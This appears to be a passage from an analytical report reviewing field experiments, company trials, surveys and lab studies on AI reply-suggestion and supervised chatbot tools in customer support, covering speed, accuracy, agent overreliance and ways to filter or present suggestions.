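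Agents with suggestions replied to customers' messages 22% faster. Estimating the effect for each batch of agents separately and then averaging the results gives about 16%. Handling time may not have fallen by as much, because agents with suggestions also sent more messages. Customers' messages also became more positive in tone, as rated by software. This doesn't show that the agents' answers were correct, since a customer may be pleased by the promise of a refund that the company later refuses to pay.

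The gains were larger for less experienced agents. According to the institute, having suggestions was equivalent to almost five months of experience. The researchers' model also predicts that a hypothetical agent with no experience would reply 70% faster.

Suggestions helped less when customers complained repeatedly about the same problem. Agents replied much faster to these customers and gave them more information, but didn't offer more solutions. In one case, a customer kept receiving the wrong deliveries. The AI could help the agent trace the problem to a new distribution centre, but the agent could offer only credits, which the customer said was "not a solution". As at Alibaba, agents lacked the authority to fix some problems, and better suggestions could not change that.

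The institute says these customers' mood improved slightly, which seems too strong. The estimated gain was 0.26 points for repeat complaints and 0.41 for cancellations, on a scale with a maximum of 2. Miscellaneous conversations, the researchers' baseline, gained 0.32, and the difference between that and the gain for repeat complaints could easily be due to chance.

Fast replies could also backfire when a chatbot had just failed to understand a customer, because she might suspect that she was still talking to a machine. In these conversations, slower replies improved customers' mood. An operator who measures only response time would count the faster replies as an improvement.

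After a chatbot failure, the share of suggestions that agents copied exactly was 1.8 percentage points lower. They may have trusted the AI less after seeing a chatbot fail, or they may have wanted to sound more human, and the data can't show which. The share rose as the day went on, by about 2 points after 40 conversations, and the researchers suspect tiredness. If they are right, agents may also accept more wrong suggestions late in a shift, so an operator should test acceptance at different times of day.

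How agents feel about suggestions can depend on the rest of their work. In Zhang and Narayandas' *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*, a field study at a meal delivery company, agents who worked only in chat felt better after they got AI, while those who also worked in other channels felt worse. The researchers think that AI changed what these agents compared their other work with.

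### When the AI answers and agents take over

In August 2024, Alibaba tested an AI system that talked to Taobao customers directly. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 647 agents and 680,676 chats. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of the agents to supervise the AI in chats about standard problems, and they still handled all other chats themselves. The remaining 345 agents handled every chat without the AI.

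The AI chatted with customers directly, and an agent could take over whenever she thought it necessary. Software also monitored the chats and called her in if the request was beyond the AI or the customer seemed frustrated. An error does more harm in this arrangement than in a tool that suggests replies, because the customer may have argued with the AI for several minutes before an agent arrives, whereas an agent can discard a wrong suggestion before the customer sees it.

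Only 5.8% of chats were of the kind that the AI could attempt. Among these, giving agents the AI shortened chats by about 15% but lowered ratings by 0.41 points. Repeat contacts within seven days rose by 2.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in the main analysis but was in a version that compared agents hour by hour. (Wang and colleagues read differences in logarithms directly as percentages, giving 16.8% instead of 15%. The figures here convert them, which makes a larger difference in the table.)

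To see when takeovers worked, the researchers matched each of 11,069 supervised chats with a similar chat that an agent without the AI had handled from the start.

| What happened | Share of supervised chats | Chat duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI finished alone | 35% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |
| Software called the agent in because the request was beyond the AI | 44% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
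| Software called the agent in because the customer was frustrated | 9% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| The agent stepped in on her own initiative | 12% | +10% | −3.2 points (uncertain) | −0.52 |

When the AI could not handle a request, agents could take over successfully. These chats took longer, but customers rated them as highly as chats handled by an agent throughout. Takeovers went much worse when the customer was frustrated. Wang and colleagues think timing is a large part of the reason, since the software usually detected frustration late, while agents who stepped in on their own initiative tended to do so earlier.

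The matching probably exaggerates how badly these rescues went. It controlled for the type of issue and the customer's history, but not for how angry the customer would have become with a human agent. Every chat in the frustrated group involved an unhappy customer, while many of the chats matched to them presumably did not. Similarly, the chats that the AI finished alone were probably easier than average, so the 48% saving is probably too large. The overall changes of 15% in duration and 0.41 points in rating don't have this problem, because they compare agents whom Alibaba assigned at random.

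Agents seemed to put slightly less effort into frustrated customers. After taking over these chats, they sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with 10.0 when they took over because the AI couldn't handle the request. They also asked fewer questions and offered fewer solutions, but showed about as much empathy. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents gave up on customers they thought they couldn't win back. In Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, one of the researchers, recommends extra training, incentives and recognition for agents who specialise in chats with frustrated customers.

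Pay may also have affected how agents supervised the AI. They earned a quality-based bonus for chats outside the AI's range, but apparently earned the same amount for chats within its range however well those went. This gave them little financial reason to watch the AI closely or step in early. It can't explain why agents tried harder with technical problems than with frustrated customers, because the pay was the same for both.

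If the matched estimates are roughly right, more than 60% of the overall fall in ratings came from chats that the AI finished alone. Customers in these chats came back no more often than those who had dealt with an agent, so the AI may have solved their problems about as well. Wang and colleagues think customers disliked the AI's style. If so, a more accurate AI would reduce takeovers but might not improve ratings.

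Chat duration does have a break-even point in this arrangement, which the earlier formula L/(G + L) can estimate. On the logarithmic scale, duration fell by 0.646 when the AI finished alone and rose by an average of about 0.20 when an agent took over. The AI therefore had to finish about 24% of its chats alone to keep the average duration from rising, and it finished 35%. The break-even point for agents' labour is probably lower, because an agent has little to do in a chat that the AI completes. But a system just above either point would still leave about three-quarters of its customers waiting for an agent to take over.

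Supervising the AI also affected the chats that agents handled alone, which became 1.8% shorter and were rated 0.09 points higher. Agents switched away from these chats less often and spent about 6 seconds less away from each one, presumably because the AI was serving some of their other customers. These chats made up 94% of the total, so their small improvement offset the large fall in ratings for chats the AI answered. Across all chats, duration fell by about 3%, and neither ratings nor repeat contacts changed significantly. Wang and colleagues therefore see a drawback in giving AI supervision to a separate team, since the agents who handle the other chats might lose this benefit.

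## Staggered rollouts, company trials and surveys

In the autumn of 2020, a Fortune 500 company that makes business software began giving some of its support agents an AI tool that suggested replies. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) covers about 3 million chats handled by 5,172 of the company's agents, 1,636 of whom got the tool. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions from small businesses in the United States. The tool used one of OpenAI's GPT models, presumably GPT-3 given the date, further trained on the company's own chats. It also linked to technical documents, but showed nothing when it had too little training data for the situation.

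### How a staggered rollout identifies an effect

Agents had to attend a three-hour online training session before they could use the tool. Only two people gave these sessions, and the company had paid for a limited number of licences, so colleagues on the same team started in different months. The average share of a team with access rose from 5% in October 2020 to about 70% in January 2021.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared changes in agents' output instead of levels, because comparing agents with and without the tool would exaggerate its effect. Agents with the tool resolved 2.5 issues an hour, while those who never got it resolved 1.7, but the first group had already resolved 2.0 an hour before they had access. For example, if an agent goes from 2.0 issues an hour to 2.5 after getting the tool, while similar colleagues still waiting for it go from 1.9 to 2.1 over the same months, the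 estimated effect is 0.5 − 0.2, or 0.3 issues an hour. The researchers also adjusted for how long each agent had been in the job, because new agents improve quickly even without the tool.

| Outcome | Average before access | Change with access |
|---|---|---|
| Issues resolved per hour | 1.97 | +0.30 (15%) |
| Average chat duration | 43 minutes | −3.7 minutes (8.5%) |
| Chats handled per hour | 2.4 | +0.37 (15%) |
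| Share of chats resolved | 82% | +1.3 points (not significant) |
| Customer satisfaction (net promoter score) | 80 | No clear change |

Shortening chats by 8.5% would let agents handle about 9% more of them. The rest of the 15% increase came from agents having more chats open at once, about 1.8 instead of 1.7 based on the averages. Measuring only chat duration would therefore miss part of the gain.

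The method assumes that agents who got the tool would otherwise have changed at the same rate as those still waiting. Managers chose who went to training and when, so they might have picked agents who were about to improve. Two checks reduce this concern. In August 2020, the company had given the tool to about half of some 50 agents, chosen at random. The researchers couldn't identify the other half, so they compared the 22 agents who had the tool with all colleagues who didn't, and found improvements similar to those in the main analysis. They also predicted each agent's starting date from the date when the first person on the team got access, which should depend less on managers' choices about individuals. The effects on chat duration and chats per hour barely changed, but the gain in resolved issues rose from 0.30 an hour to 0.55 because the estimated improvement in the share of chats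 resolved was larger. The evidence is therefore firmer on speed than on correctness.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured how often agents followed suggestions, but not how often the suggestions were right. So we can't tell from the rollout how far the tool was above break-even accuracy, though several of its results give indirect evidence.

### Following more and gaining more

Agents followed 38% of suggestions on average, counting those they copied and those they retyped in very similar words. The researchers divided agents into five groups by how many suggestions they followed in their first month. The group that followed the fewest resolved about 10% more issues an hour than before, and the group that followed the most resolved close to 25% more.

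Newer agents followed somewhat more suggestions at first (37%, compared with 30% for agents with over a year in the job), and the tool helped newer agents more. Some of the difference in gains between agents who followed many suggestions and those who followed few may therefore come from inexperience. Enthusiastic agents may also have followed more suggestions and tried harder to improve in other ways. For both reasons, the difference in gains doesn't establish that agents who follow few suggestions should follow more.

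Better suggestions can also cause both. Suppose two agents each accept 60% of correct suggestions and 10% of wrong ones, but the model is right on 80% of the first agent's questions and 30% of the second's. The first will accept 50% of her suggestions and the second 25%, although they are equally careful. If a manager told the second agent to accept 50%, she would have to accept at least 20 wrong suggestions in every 100, up from 7, because only 30 are correct. This company sent chats to whichever agent was free, so such differences were probably small. They could be large in a support centre that sends billing questions to one team and technical faults to another.

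Agents, especially those who had followed few suggestions at first, followed more as the months passed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues take this as a sign that agents came to value the tool. But growing use can also mean that agents have stopped checking the suggestions. The most skilled agents increased their use as quickly as the others, even though the quality of their work fell slightly.

Even the agents who followed the fewest suggestions gained about 10%. They may have used the linked documents or taken ideas from suggestions without copying them, and neither counts as following a suggestion.

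### Common problems, rare problems and the best agents

The tool helped most with moderately rare problems. Half of all chats were about the two most common topics, payroll or taxes and account access, and the tool shortened these chats by about 10%. It shortened chats about the rarest tenth of problems by 11%, and chats about the next-rarest 15% by 14%.

These differences are modest, but they fit the pattern in the benefits experiment, where the gain depended on how the model's accuracy compared with the caseworker's. Agents already know how to reset a password, so even a very accurate suggestion adds little. On the rarest problems, the model had few examples to learn from. On moderately rare problems, it had seen enough cases to be useful, while many agents had not. The same model can also help one agent more than another on the same question. When the researchers held a topic's overall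 frequency constant, the tool shortened chats by 15% on the problems an agent had met least often and by 10% on those the agent had met most often.

The least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36% more issues an hour with the tool. The most skilled fifth resolved no more than before, and their resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell by small but statistically significant amounts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the suggestions may have distracted these agents, or led them to send an adequate reply instead of writing a better one. Wrong suggestions could also have caused these declines.

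As with Ni and colleagues' top performers at Alibaba, regression to the mean could explain some of the decline. The skill ranking included resolution rates and satisfaction, so some agents probably ranked highly because they had been lucky. The researchers checked for this and found that resolutions per hour kept rising in every skill group, but that check doesn't cover the two measures that fell. Quality also fell slightly among agents with more than a year in the job, which is more convincing evidence of a real decline. The researchers grouped these agents by experience rather than past results, so luck can't explain the drop in the same way. Operators should take the possibility of harm to their best agents more seriously than the Alibaba experiment alone would justify.

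### When the suggestions disappeared

The tool sometimes failed. On September 10, 2020, for example, an engineer's test crashed the system, and the share of chats with no suggestions rose from the usual 30–40% to almost 100%. If agents had only been copying suggestions, their chats during outages should have been as long as before the rollout.

During outages, agents who had used the tool for several months still finished chats faster than they had before getting it. Those who had used it for only a month were hardly faster. The improvement appeared among agents who had followed many suggestions from the start, but not among those who had usually ignored them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that agents had learned from the suggestions. The estimates are rough, because outages were rare and may have coincided with unusual chats. Taken literally, they imply that experienced users saved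 more time during outages (15–25%) than when the tool was working (10–15%), which is hard to believe.

If agents learn from the suggestions, their unaided accuracy rises, and a model must be more accurate to be worth showing. A tool that helps a new agent in January may help her little by June unless it improves too. Learning also makes a test that switches the tool off for a day understate its benefit, because agents keep part of that benefit without it.

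### What companies report from their own trials

Comcast's month-long trial in late 2023 involved hundreds of chat agents. The 10% saving that Rome and colleagues report compares conversations in which agents used the new question-answering tool with those in which they used the older search. Agents chose which to use, so the conversations may have differed in difficulty. For example, if simple questions took 300 seconds and hard ones 500 with either tool, and 70% of the questions put to the new tool were simple, compared with 50% of those put to the old search, the averages would be 360 and 400 seconds. That 10% difference would come entirely from the mix of questions.

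Even if the saving is real, it applies only to conversations in which the agent searches. If agents search in a third of conversations, a 10% saving in those reduces total handling time by roughly 3%.

When agents left feedback, they gave the tool's answers a thumbs-up nearly 80% of the time. This rate doesn't measure the accuracy of the suggestions, because agents can approve a wrong answer and few left feedback. The later improvement in document ranking had no clear effect on handling time, but it reduced the share of questions with no answer by 12%.

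Bank of America reports that EricaAssist, a tool for its more than 18,000 customer service staff, saves nearly one minute per call. The tool summarises why a client is calling and suggests next steps, and the bank designed the latest version to do so in under three seconds (Bacudo, 2026, *Bank of America adds AI to EricaAssist for faster calls*). The bank gives no accuracy figure. It also gives no average call length, so the percentage saving is unknown, and no comparison group, so a change in the mix of calls could explain the saving.

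Agrawal, De Maria and colleagues (2025) report a larger saving in *Redefining CX with Agentic AI*, from a trial of their employer's product, Minerva CQ, at an unnamed client. Fifty agents with the tool averaged 2 minutes 55 seconds per call, 38% less than the 4 minutes 43 seconds averaged by fifty agents without it. The trial covered about 40,000 service and sales calls. The two groups had the same routing rules and products, but the paper doesn't explain how the company assigned agents to them. With only 50 agents in each group, a few fast ones could noticeably change a group's average.

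The paper breaks down one source of delay, the wait for the tool's answers. Over 10,000 calls, the tool answered about 7,000 queries from a store of checked answers in under half a second each, instead of generating an answer in 5 to 9 seconds. This saved about 6 seconds on each of those queries, or an average of 4 seconds per call, a small part of the 108-second difference. A slightly higher share of enquiries led to a booking with the tool (4.83%) than without it (4.61%), but given the published numbers of enquiries, that difference could easily be due to chance.

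*Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) reports better evidence from the technology company T-Tech. The researchers trained a model on agents' recorded actions, had agents accept or correct its proposals, and then let it carry out the steps it was most likely to get right. In a test with about 15,000 customers per group, the time agents actively spent per customer fell from 227 seconds to 139. Reviewers who didn't know which group a case came from found no significant difference in correctness.

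However, the model completed 45% of sessions without an agent, and these counted as zero seconds. If each customer had one session, the remaining 55% must have taken agents about 253 seconds each, longer than the original average. The harder cases probably stayed with agents, so this doesn't mean the model slowed agents down. But the 39% saving comes mainly from taking work away from agents, so it is weak evidence of how much suggestions help with the work that remains.

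### Trials that companies don't publish

Companies have little reason to publish a trial in which their tool made no difference. Suppose 100 companies test tools that have no effect on handling time, and chance makes their estimates vary with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. About 16 will find a saving of more than 5%. If only those 16 publish, their average reported saving will be about 7.6%, close to the gain in the Fortune 500 rollout. That rollout covered thousands of agents, so this doesn't make its result suspect, but small vendor trials warrant much more scepticism.

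Selective publication makes break-even accuracy especially hard to estimate. The estimate needs results from tools too inaccurate to help, and companies tend to withdraw such tools quietly. Even reports of successful trials often omit the necessary numbers. Comcast gives answer quality only as a relative improvement, and Zhao and colleagues' main result for agents' use of suggestions at Airbnb is a 4.5% increase. Operators can't work out from either figure how many suggestions were wrong.

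### How accurate support models were in 2026

Companies published more accuracy figures in 2026, but they measured very different things. Borovkov and colleagues studied suggested actions. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) tested a T-Tech chatbot that answers customers directly. In *Frustratingly Easy Agentic RAG via Portable Skills* (Bako, Min and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote step-by-step guidance for Airbnb's support agents.

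| What the model produced | Who it was for | Result | Who or what judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next actions at T-Tech | Agents | 65% matched what the agent did | Automatic comparison with records |
| Suggested messages at T-Tech | Agents | 51% accepted | The agents |
| Chatbot conversations at T-Tech | Customers | 91% contained no error | Human experts |
| Guidance at Airbnb | Agents | 99% equivalent to approved guidance | A language model |
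| Quotations supporting that guidance | Agents | 83% sufficient to work out the right steps | A language model |

The 51% acceptance rate for messages is the only figure in the table from agents deciding on suggestions during live work. It is probably lower than the messages' accuracy. Agents accepted 92% of suggested transfers and 87% of suggested clicks, which leave less room for differences in style. Borovkov and colleagues attributed 37% of rejections, across all kinds of suggestions, to agents' preferences or to optional steps. If the same share held for messages, about 69% of messages would have been acceptable. Some accepted messages must also have been wrong, so the true figure could be lower than 69%.

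Matching the agent's next action is also a harsh test, but it allows a comparison between models. The 65% came from a small model trained on T-Tech's own records. The best general-purpose model in the test, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 33% with only written instructions and the same view of the case. Newer models may do better, but a model's strong results elsewhere won't necessarily carry over to an operator's own procedures.

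The chatbot's 91% covers conversations with customers, many of which it could finish alone. An agent-facing tool would also have to handle the ones the chatbot passes on. Stoianov and colleagues tested the model separately on 500 conversations that an older chatbot had failed to finish. A language model acting as judge flagged 8.6% of its text answers for unsupported claims or broken rules, compared with 17.5% for GPT-5.5. But its responses met the customer's need only 71.5% of the time, according to the judge, compared with 86% for GPT-5.5. Which model suits agents better depends on which errors they catch. Agents can discard an irrelevant reply in a few seconds, but a false statement about a bonus may reach the customer if they miss it.

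The same researchers checked 8,680 factual claims in replies that human agents had written. The documents and customer records available to the model fully supported only 75% of them. About half of the unsupported claims depended on customer records that were missing or incomplete. In such cases, the agent may know something that the model could not infer even with better reasoning.

Airbnb's 99% accuracy figure is the least comparable with what an agent sees. Bako and colleagues used 132 cases that already had guidance approved by experienced staff, which may have excluded cases where nobody was sure what to do. The model received the agent's internal notes and the conversation with the customer, which may be more than is available when an agent first needs help. It also took about 90 seconds per case, while Airbnb's existing assistant takes 8 or 9. The researchers present the model as a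 tool for work that can wait, with a person reviewing every case.

Other companies report outcomes that measure correctness less directly. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) compares the satisfaction of customers served by the Brazilian bank Nubank's chatbots with that of customers served by expert human agents. Four of the five chatbots came within about 10 points of the human agents, but the one for overdue debts was 23.6 points behind. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test at the same bank, in which changing the model raised the share of customers who finished without asking for a human by 8.8 points. That measure may count customers who give up as successes.

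### What agents say about wrong suggestions

Interviews can reveal drawbacks that companies don't record. For *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant*, Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 agents at a power company's call centre in China. Some of the researchers worked for the power company, so the study was only partly independent. The AI assistant transcribed calls and drafted the record of each one. Agents valued the transcript, particularly when customers read out numbers quickly, and one used it to continue a call after his headset stopped working.

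The drafts were less useful. One team leader said she might have finished sooner by typing the record herself than by trimming a wordy draft. The tool also filled in customers' addresses and used them to choose which local unit got the job. She said that accepting its choices without checking would cause many errors, and that correcting them meant going back through the same window. A wrong address could therefore send the work to the wrong place, and the time spent fixing the mistake would not be included in the call's handling time. Agents also ignored the tool's warnings about customers' emotions, saying it mistook loud voices for anger. This resembles the response to false alarms in the cockpit experiments.

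Union surveys cover more workers but ask about AI more broadly. A South Korean union federation's research institute surveyed 168 call-centre workers in late 2025, as Lee (2026) reports in *S. Korea*. It found that 63% had dealt with complaints about AI systems and 61% said working conditions had worsened. Many of the complaints probably concerned chatbots that customers had to get past before reaching a person. In the United States, the Communications Workers of America (CWA) ran a survey with researchers at Cornell and McMaster universities in 2023. It had nearly 3,000 respondents, according to Salaam's statement for the union. The CWA found that many AI tools were associated with more stress and less job satisfaction, while some improved agents' work by adding to their skills. Neither survey isolates the effect of wrong suggestions, and both unions have an interest in how companies introduce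 AI.

Vendors ask about suggestions more directly, but they have a commercial interest in the answers. UJET, which sells contact-centre software, surveyed 250 American agents for *The Agent and AI Disconnect* (2026) and uses the results to argue that companies should replace older tools. All of the agents said that AI saved them time, and 37% said it made routine contacts 26–50% faster, far more than the 8.5% reduction in chat duration that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured. In another vendor's webinar poll, *Industry Poll Reveals Confidence Gap as AI Agent Assist Adoption Accelerates*, none of the 46 contact-centre leaders was confident that agent-assist tools were working well, but only about 14 were using one.

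In UJET's survey, 93% of agents felt the need to check information from AI before using it with a customer, but only 15% called its live recommendations unreliable or inaccurate. Agents who feel that need may still not check carefully, just as the clinicians who labelled medical notes missed some terms. The survey also doesn't show that 85% of suggestions were right, since agents may be no better at judging accuracy than the benefits caseworkers were.

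## Choosing which suggestions to show and testing the effect on agents

An operator can change how a model affects agents without changing the model. Hiding weak suggestions saves agents reading time, while other measures get agents to check the suggestions they see, which usually adds a few seconds per suggestion. Most of the evidence on these measures comes from students, online participants and computer simulations, so an operator needs a way to test them on its own agents.

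### Hiding weak suggestions

The display rule derived earlier hides a suggestion when its chance of being right is below break-even accuracy. Mozannar and colleagues tested a similar filter on logs from 535 programmers who used Copilot. They trained a model to predict which suggestions programmers would accept, then estimated how many past suggestions it could have hidden. A mild filter could have hidden 25% of them, and programmers had rejected 95% of those. A strict one could have hidden 53%, of which programmers had rejected 91%. The filter takes about 10 milliseconds to run. The logs came from real work, but the programmers worked without the filter.

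Programmers accepted 22.5% of the suggestions in the test data, so the mild filter would have hidden about 6% of the suggestions they accepted, and the strict one about 20%. With LivePerson's timings, in which discarding a suggestion takes 5 seconds and using one saves 25, the mild filter would save a net 0.9 seconds per suggestion and the strict one 1.3 seconds. Mozannar and colleagues calculate that the strict filter would have raised the acceptance rate to 45.6%, but they expect this is an overestimate. Subtracting all the accepted suggestions it would have hidden lowers the rate to about 38%.

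If people can read a suggestion almost instantly, hiding it may save no time. Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete*, trained a program to decide when to show a suggested word. In simulations with a user who made no typos and accepted every correct word, the program scored 9.37 on a measure of time saved. A rule that showed the top word whenever its probability was above 30% scored 9.27, and the difference was within the margin of error.

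The researchers then timed nine people typing 42 sentences with and without suggestions. A correct suggestion delayed the next keystroke by about 9 milliseconds and a wrong one by about 50. When they added these delays to the simulation, always showing the top word was fastest, although they cite earlier research in which people disliked constant suggestions. The simulation assumed that writing one character takes 521 milliseconds, a figure from a device that detects handwriting from muscle signals, so a correct word saved much more time than it would at a keyboard. A suggested reply takes a support agent about 5 seconds to read, a hundred times as long as the delay from a wrong word, so this result doesn't justify showing agents every suggestion.

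Hiding some suggestions can also change how people treat the rest. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 455 online participants who each made eight personal finance decisions. They chose an option, saw any advice from the AI and could then change their choice. One group always got advice. The other group learned that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and saw "No advice available" on two of the first six decisions. Both groups got advice on the last two decisions.

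Among the 30% of participants who rated their own financial skills highest, those who had seen the AI withhold advice accepted its advice on the last two decisions 53.3% of the time, compared with 38.2% for those who had always received advice. The other participants accepted it 68.1% of the time with withholding and 73.4% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers withheld advice at random and all the advice was sound, so better advice doesn't explain the higher acceptance among the self-rated experts.

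However, they may have been responding partly to less annoying advice. The other group, in place of the two withheld pieces of advice, got recommendations to switch to a different option, even when the one they had picked was equally good. Because the AI was never wrong, the experiment also can't show whether experts would accept more wrong advice. If the result holds in support, withholding advice could reduce underreliance among experienced agents, but probably not among new ones.

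In a large experiment, Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, found that people made better decisions when an algorithm gave advice only when it was likely to help than when it always gave advice. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) found in simulations that withholding advice helped when the simulated person was bad at telling good advice from bad. Showing all the advice was best when the person accepted it only if it improved the result and considering it took no effort.

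### Passing questions to a person

Some support systems apply a confidence threshold before an agent gets involved. Oshrat, Aumann and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Customer Service Combining Human Operators and Virtual Agents*, built a chatbot for people playing a game about assembling computers. When a player asked a question, the bot searched its records for a similar one. If the match was close enough, the bot checked that this was what the player meant and gave the stored answer. Otherwise, or if the answer didn't help, the question went to a human, whose reply the bot could reuse for later players. The researchers set the threshold high because they would rather the bot send a human a question it could have answered than give a wrong answer.

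They tested the system in role-play. While 41 people played customers, the bot built up its records, and by the 30th session it was answering about half of the questions. Another 20 people then compared two arrangements, one in which a human served 18 customers with the bot and one in which a human served 11 without it. Customers waited about as long for the human in both (62 and 63 seconds), but got an answer in 51 seconds on average with the bot and 91 without it. Only one customer per session was real, and the others were placeholders that took up the human's time. The researchers had chosen 18 and 11 to make the waits similar, so the difference in customers served doesn't measure a gain in productivity.

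A bot that answers half of the questions removes much less than half of the work, because it answers the easy ones. In some of Oshrat and colleagues' simulations, easy questions take a human 1 minute and hard ones take 5. If half of the questions are easy, the human spends an average of 3 minutes per incoming question, and the bot reduces that average by only half a minute. The researchers' queueing formula implies that the human could then take on 20% more customers without making them wait longer.

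The players could also see immediately whether an answer worked, because the computer either started or didn't. Support customers often can't tell, so their approval is a poor basis for setting the threshold.

### Showing confidence and reasons

An operator can show doubtful suggestions with a confidence score, rather than hide them, and let agents decide. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with students and an AI that was right on six questions out of ten. When 100 students solved visual puzzles, those who saw the AI's probability for every option got 60.5% right, the highest score of any group but not significantly better than that of students who saw only the AI's answer. Another 80 students answered logic questions from a law school admission test.

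| What students saw | Correct AI answers followed | Wrong AI answers corrected | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Showing the AI's probabilities didn't help on the logic questions, likely because the AI often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. Showing agents a badly calibrated score may therefore be worse than showing none. The main results cover accuracy but not time, so we don't know how much time reading the probabilities adds.

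An operator with good confidence scores may gain more by using them as a filter. For the visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues simulated a rule that counted the AI's answer only when its top probability was well ahead of the next, and the student's answer otherwise. Applied to answers the students had already given, this rule would have been right 69.5% of the time, but the result needs a fresh test.

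Professionals may not use confidence information well either. The clinicians who labelled medical notes corrected no more errors with high- and low-confidence flags than without them. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), people who planned nurses' shifts felt less confident in their decisions when a design showed uncertainty, but their confidence was not significantly related to their performance. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) recommends expressing confidence in a form people can act on. A support agent would probably find "check the delivery date" more useful than "72%".

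Citing the source policy gives agents something to check a suggestion against. The closest evidence is on AI explanations, and it is mixed. The explanations helped a great deal on the logic questions but did not significantly improve accuracy on the visual puzzles. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which explanations made participants rely more on the AI, mostly when it was wrong. Their decisions were no more accurate overall, and the most persuasive explanations slowed them down considerably.

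Effort may explain the difference. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task. A student can compare an explanation of a logic question with the text, but translating a verbal explanation into shapes is hard. By the same reasoning, a link to a 20-page returns policy is unlikely to help an agent, but showing the sentence that sets the time limit next to the order date might. At 240 words a minute, a 15-word sentence takes about 4 seconds to read, and a 100-word paragraph takes about 25 seconds.

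### Making agents stop and think

Extra checking takes time on every suggestion but saves time only on wrong ones. On the earlier timings, repairing an accepted error takes 180 seconds and writing a reply after rejecting one takes 30, so each extra error caught saves 150 seconds. Suppose suggestions are 80% accurate and a measure reduces the share of wrong ones that agents accept from 50% to 30%. Agents then catch 4 more errors per 100 suggestions, which saves 600 seconds. The measure saves time overall if it takes less than 6 seconds per suggestion. At 95% accuracy, it would have to take less than 1.5 seconds. Quoting one sentence of policy is therefore worthwhile at 80% accuracy if it reduces accepted errors that much, but quoting a paragraph isn't.

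Asking agents for their own answer before they see the suggestion should make them less likely to adopt it without thinking. In another of Cohen and colleagues' experiments, 27 students solved visual puzzles this way. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after they saw the AI's answer. When their answer differed from the AI's, they switched 82% of the time if they were least confident in their own and 36% if they were most confident. They remained fairly open to advice after committing to an answer, but the experiment had no comparison group that saw the AI's answer first.

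People can still abandon a right answer after committing to it. In *Multi-Round Human—AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) had 50 people glance at a picture, guess how many shapes it contained by giving a range of three numbers, and then see the AI's list of possible numbers. With one version of the AI, people whose range included the right number abandoned it in 35.3% of cases when the AI's list left it out, compared with 5.1% when the list included it. Everyone again answered before seeing the AI's list, so the experiment shows that answering first doesn't always protect a right answer, but not how much it helps.

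*AI Watchdog* reviews research in which making people commit to an answer first, or withholding information from them, reduced automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations did. But three measures of this kind did not reduce bias in a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites earlier work in which the measures that reduced overreliance most were often the most frustrating to use.

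For suggested replies, it makes little sense to have agents answer first, because a suggestion can't save time for an agent who has already written her own reply. She could instead start by picking a diagnosis or choosing between "refund" and "no refund". Desmond and colleagues' crowdworkers took 9.4 seconds to pick one of 21 kinds of request unaided. That exceeds the 6-second limit, although part of it is thinking that an agent would do anyway. If each accepted error takes 600 seconds to repair, the limit rises to about 23 seconds, so answering first suits large refunds better than routine replies.

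A confirmation step is quicker, but the most striking figure comes from a simulation. *SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) simulated psychologists making 480,000 decisions as they reviewed an AI's ratings of 276 clinical interviews. Requiring an extra click to override the AI raised acceptance of its ratings by 22.9 percentage points. The rise came from an assumption that psychologists who only weakly preferred to override a rating would accept it if the click was required. The reported delays, almost all below 139 milliseconds, are software response times and don't include the time a person would take to read the prompt.

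The click was also in the wrong place for an operator worried about overreliance, because making suggestions harder to reject encourages agents to accept wrong ones. The extra step should come before accepting. If that step takes 2 seconds and suggestions are 80% accurate, it has to lower the share of wrong suggestions that agents accept by about 7 percentage points to save time. At 95% accuracy, the reduction has to be 27 points, which is a lot to expect from a click that soon becomes a habit. Asking for confirmation only when an action moves money or changes an account would avoid most of the added time.

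### Scoring suggestions before the trial

To find the threshold in its own work, an operator first needs to know how accurate the model is. Experts should score a sample of suggestions using the same policies and customer records that agents have, without seeing what the agent did. The sample should include suggestions that the current display threshold hides, because the trial may lower that threshold.

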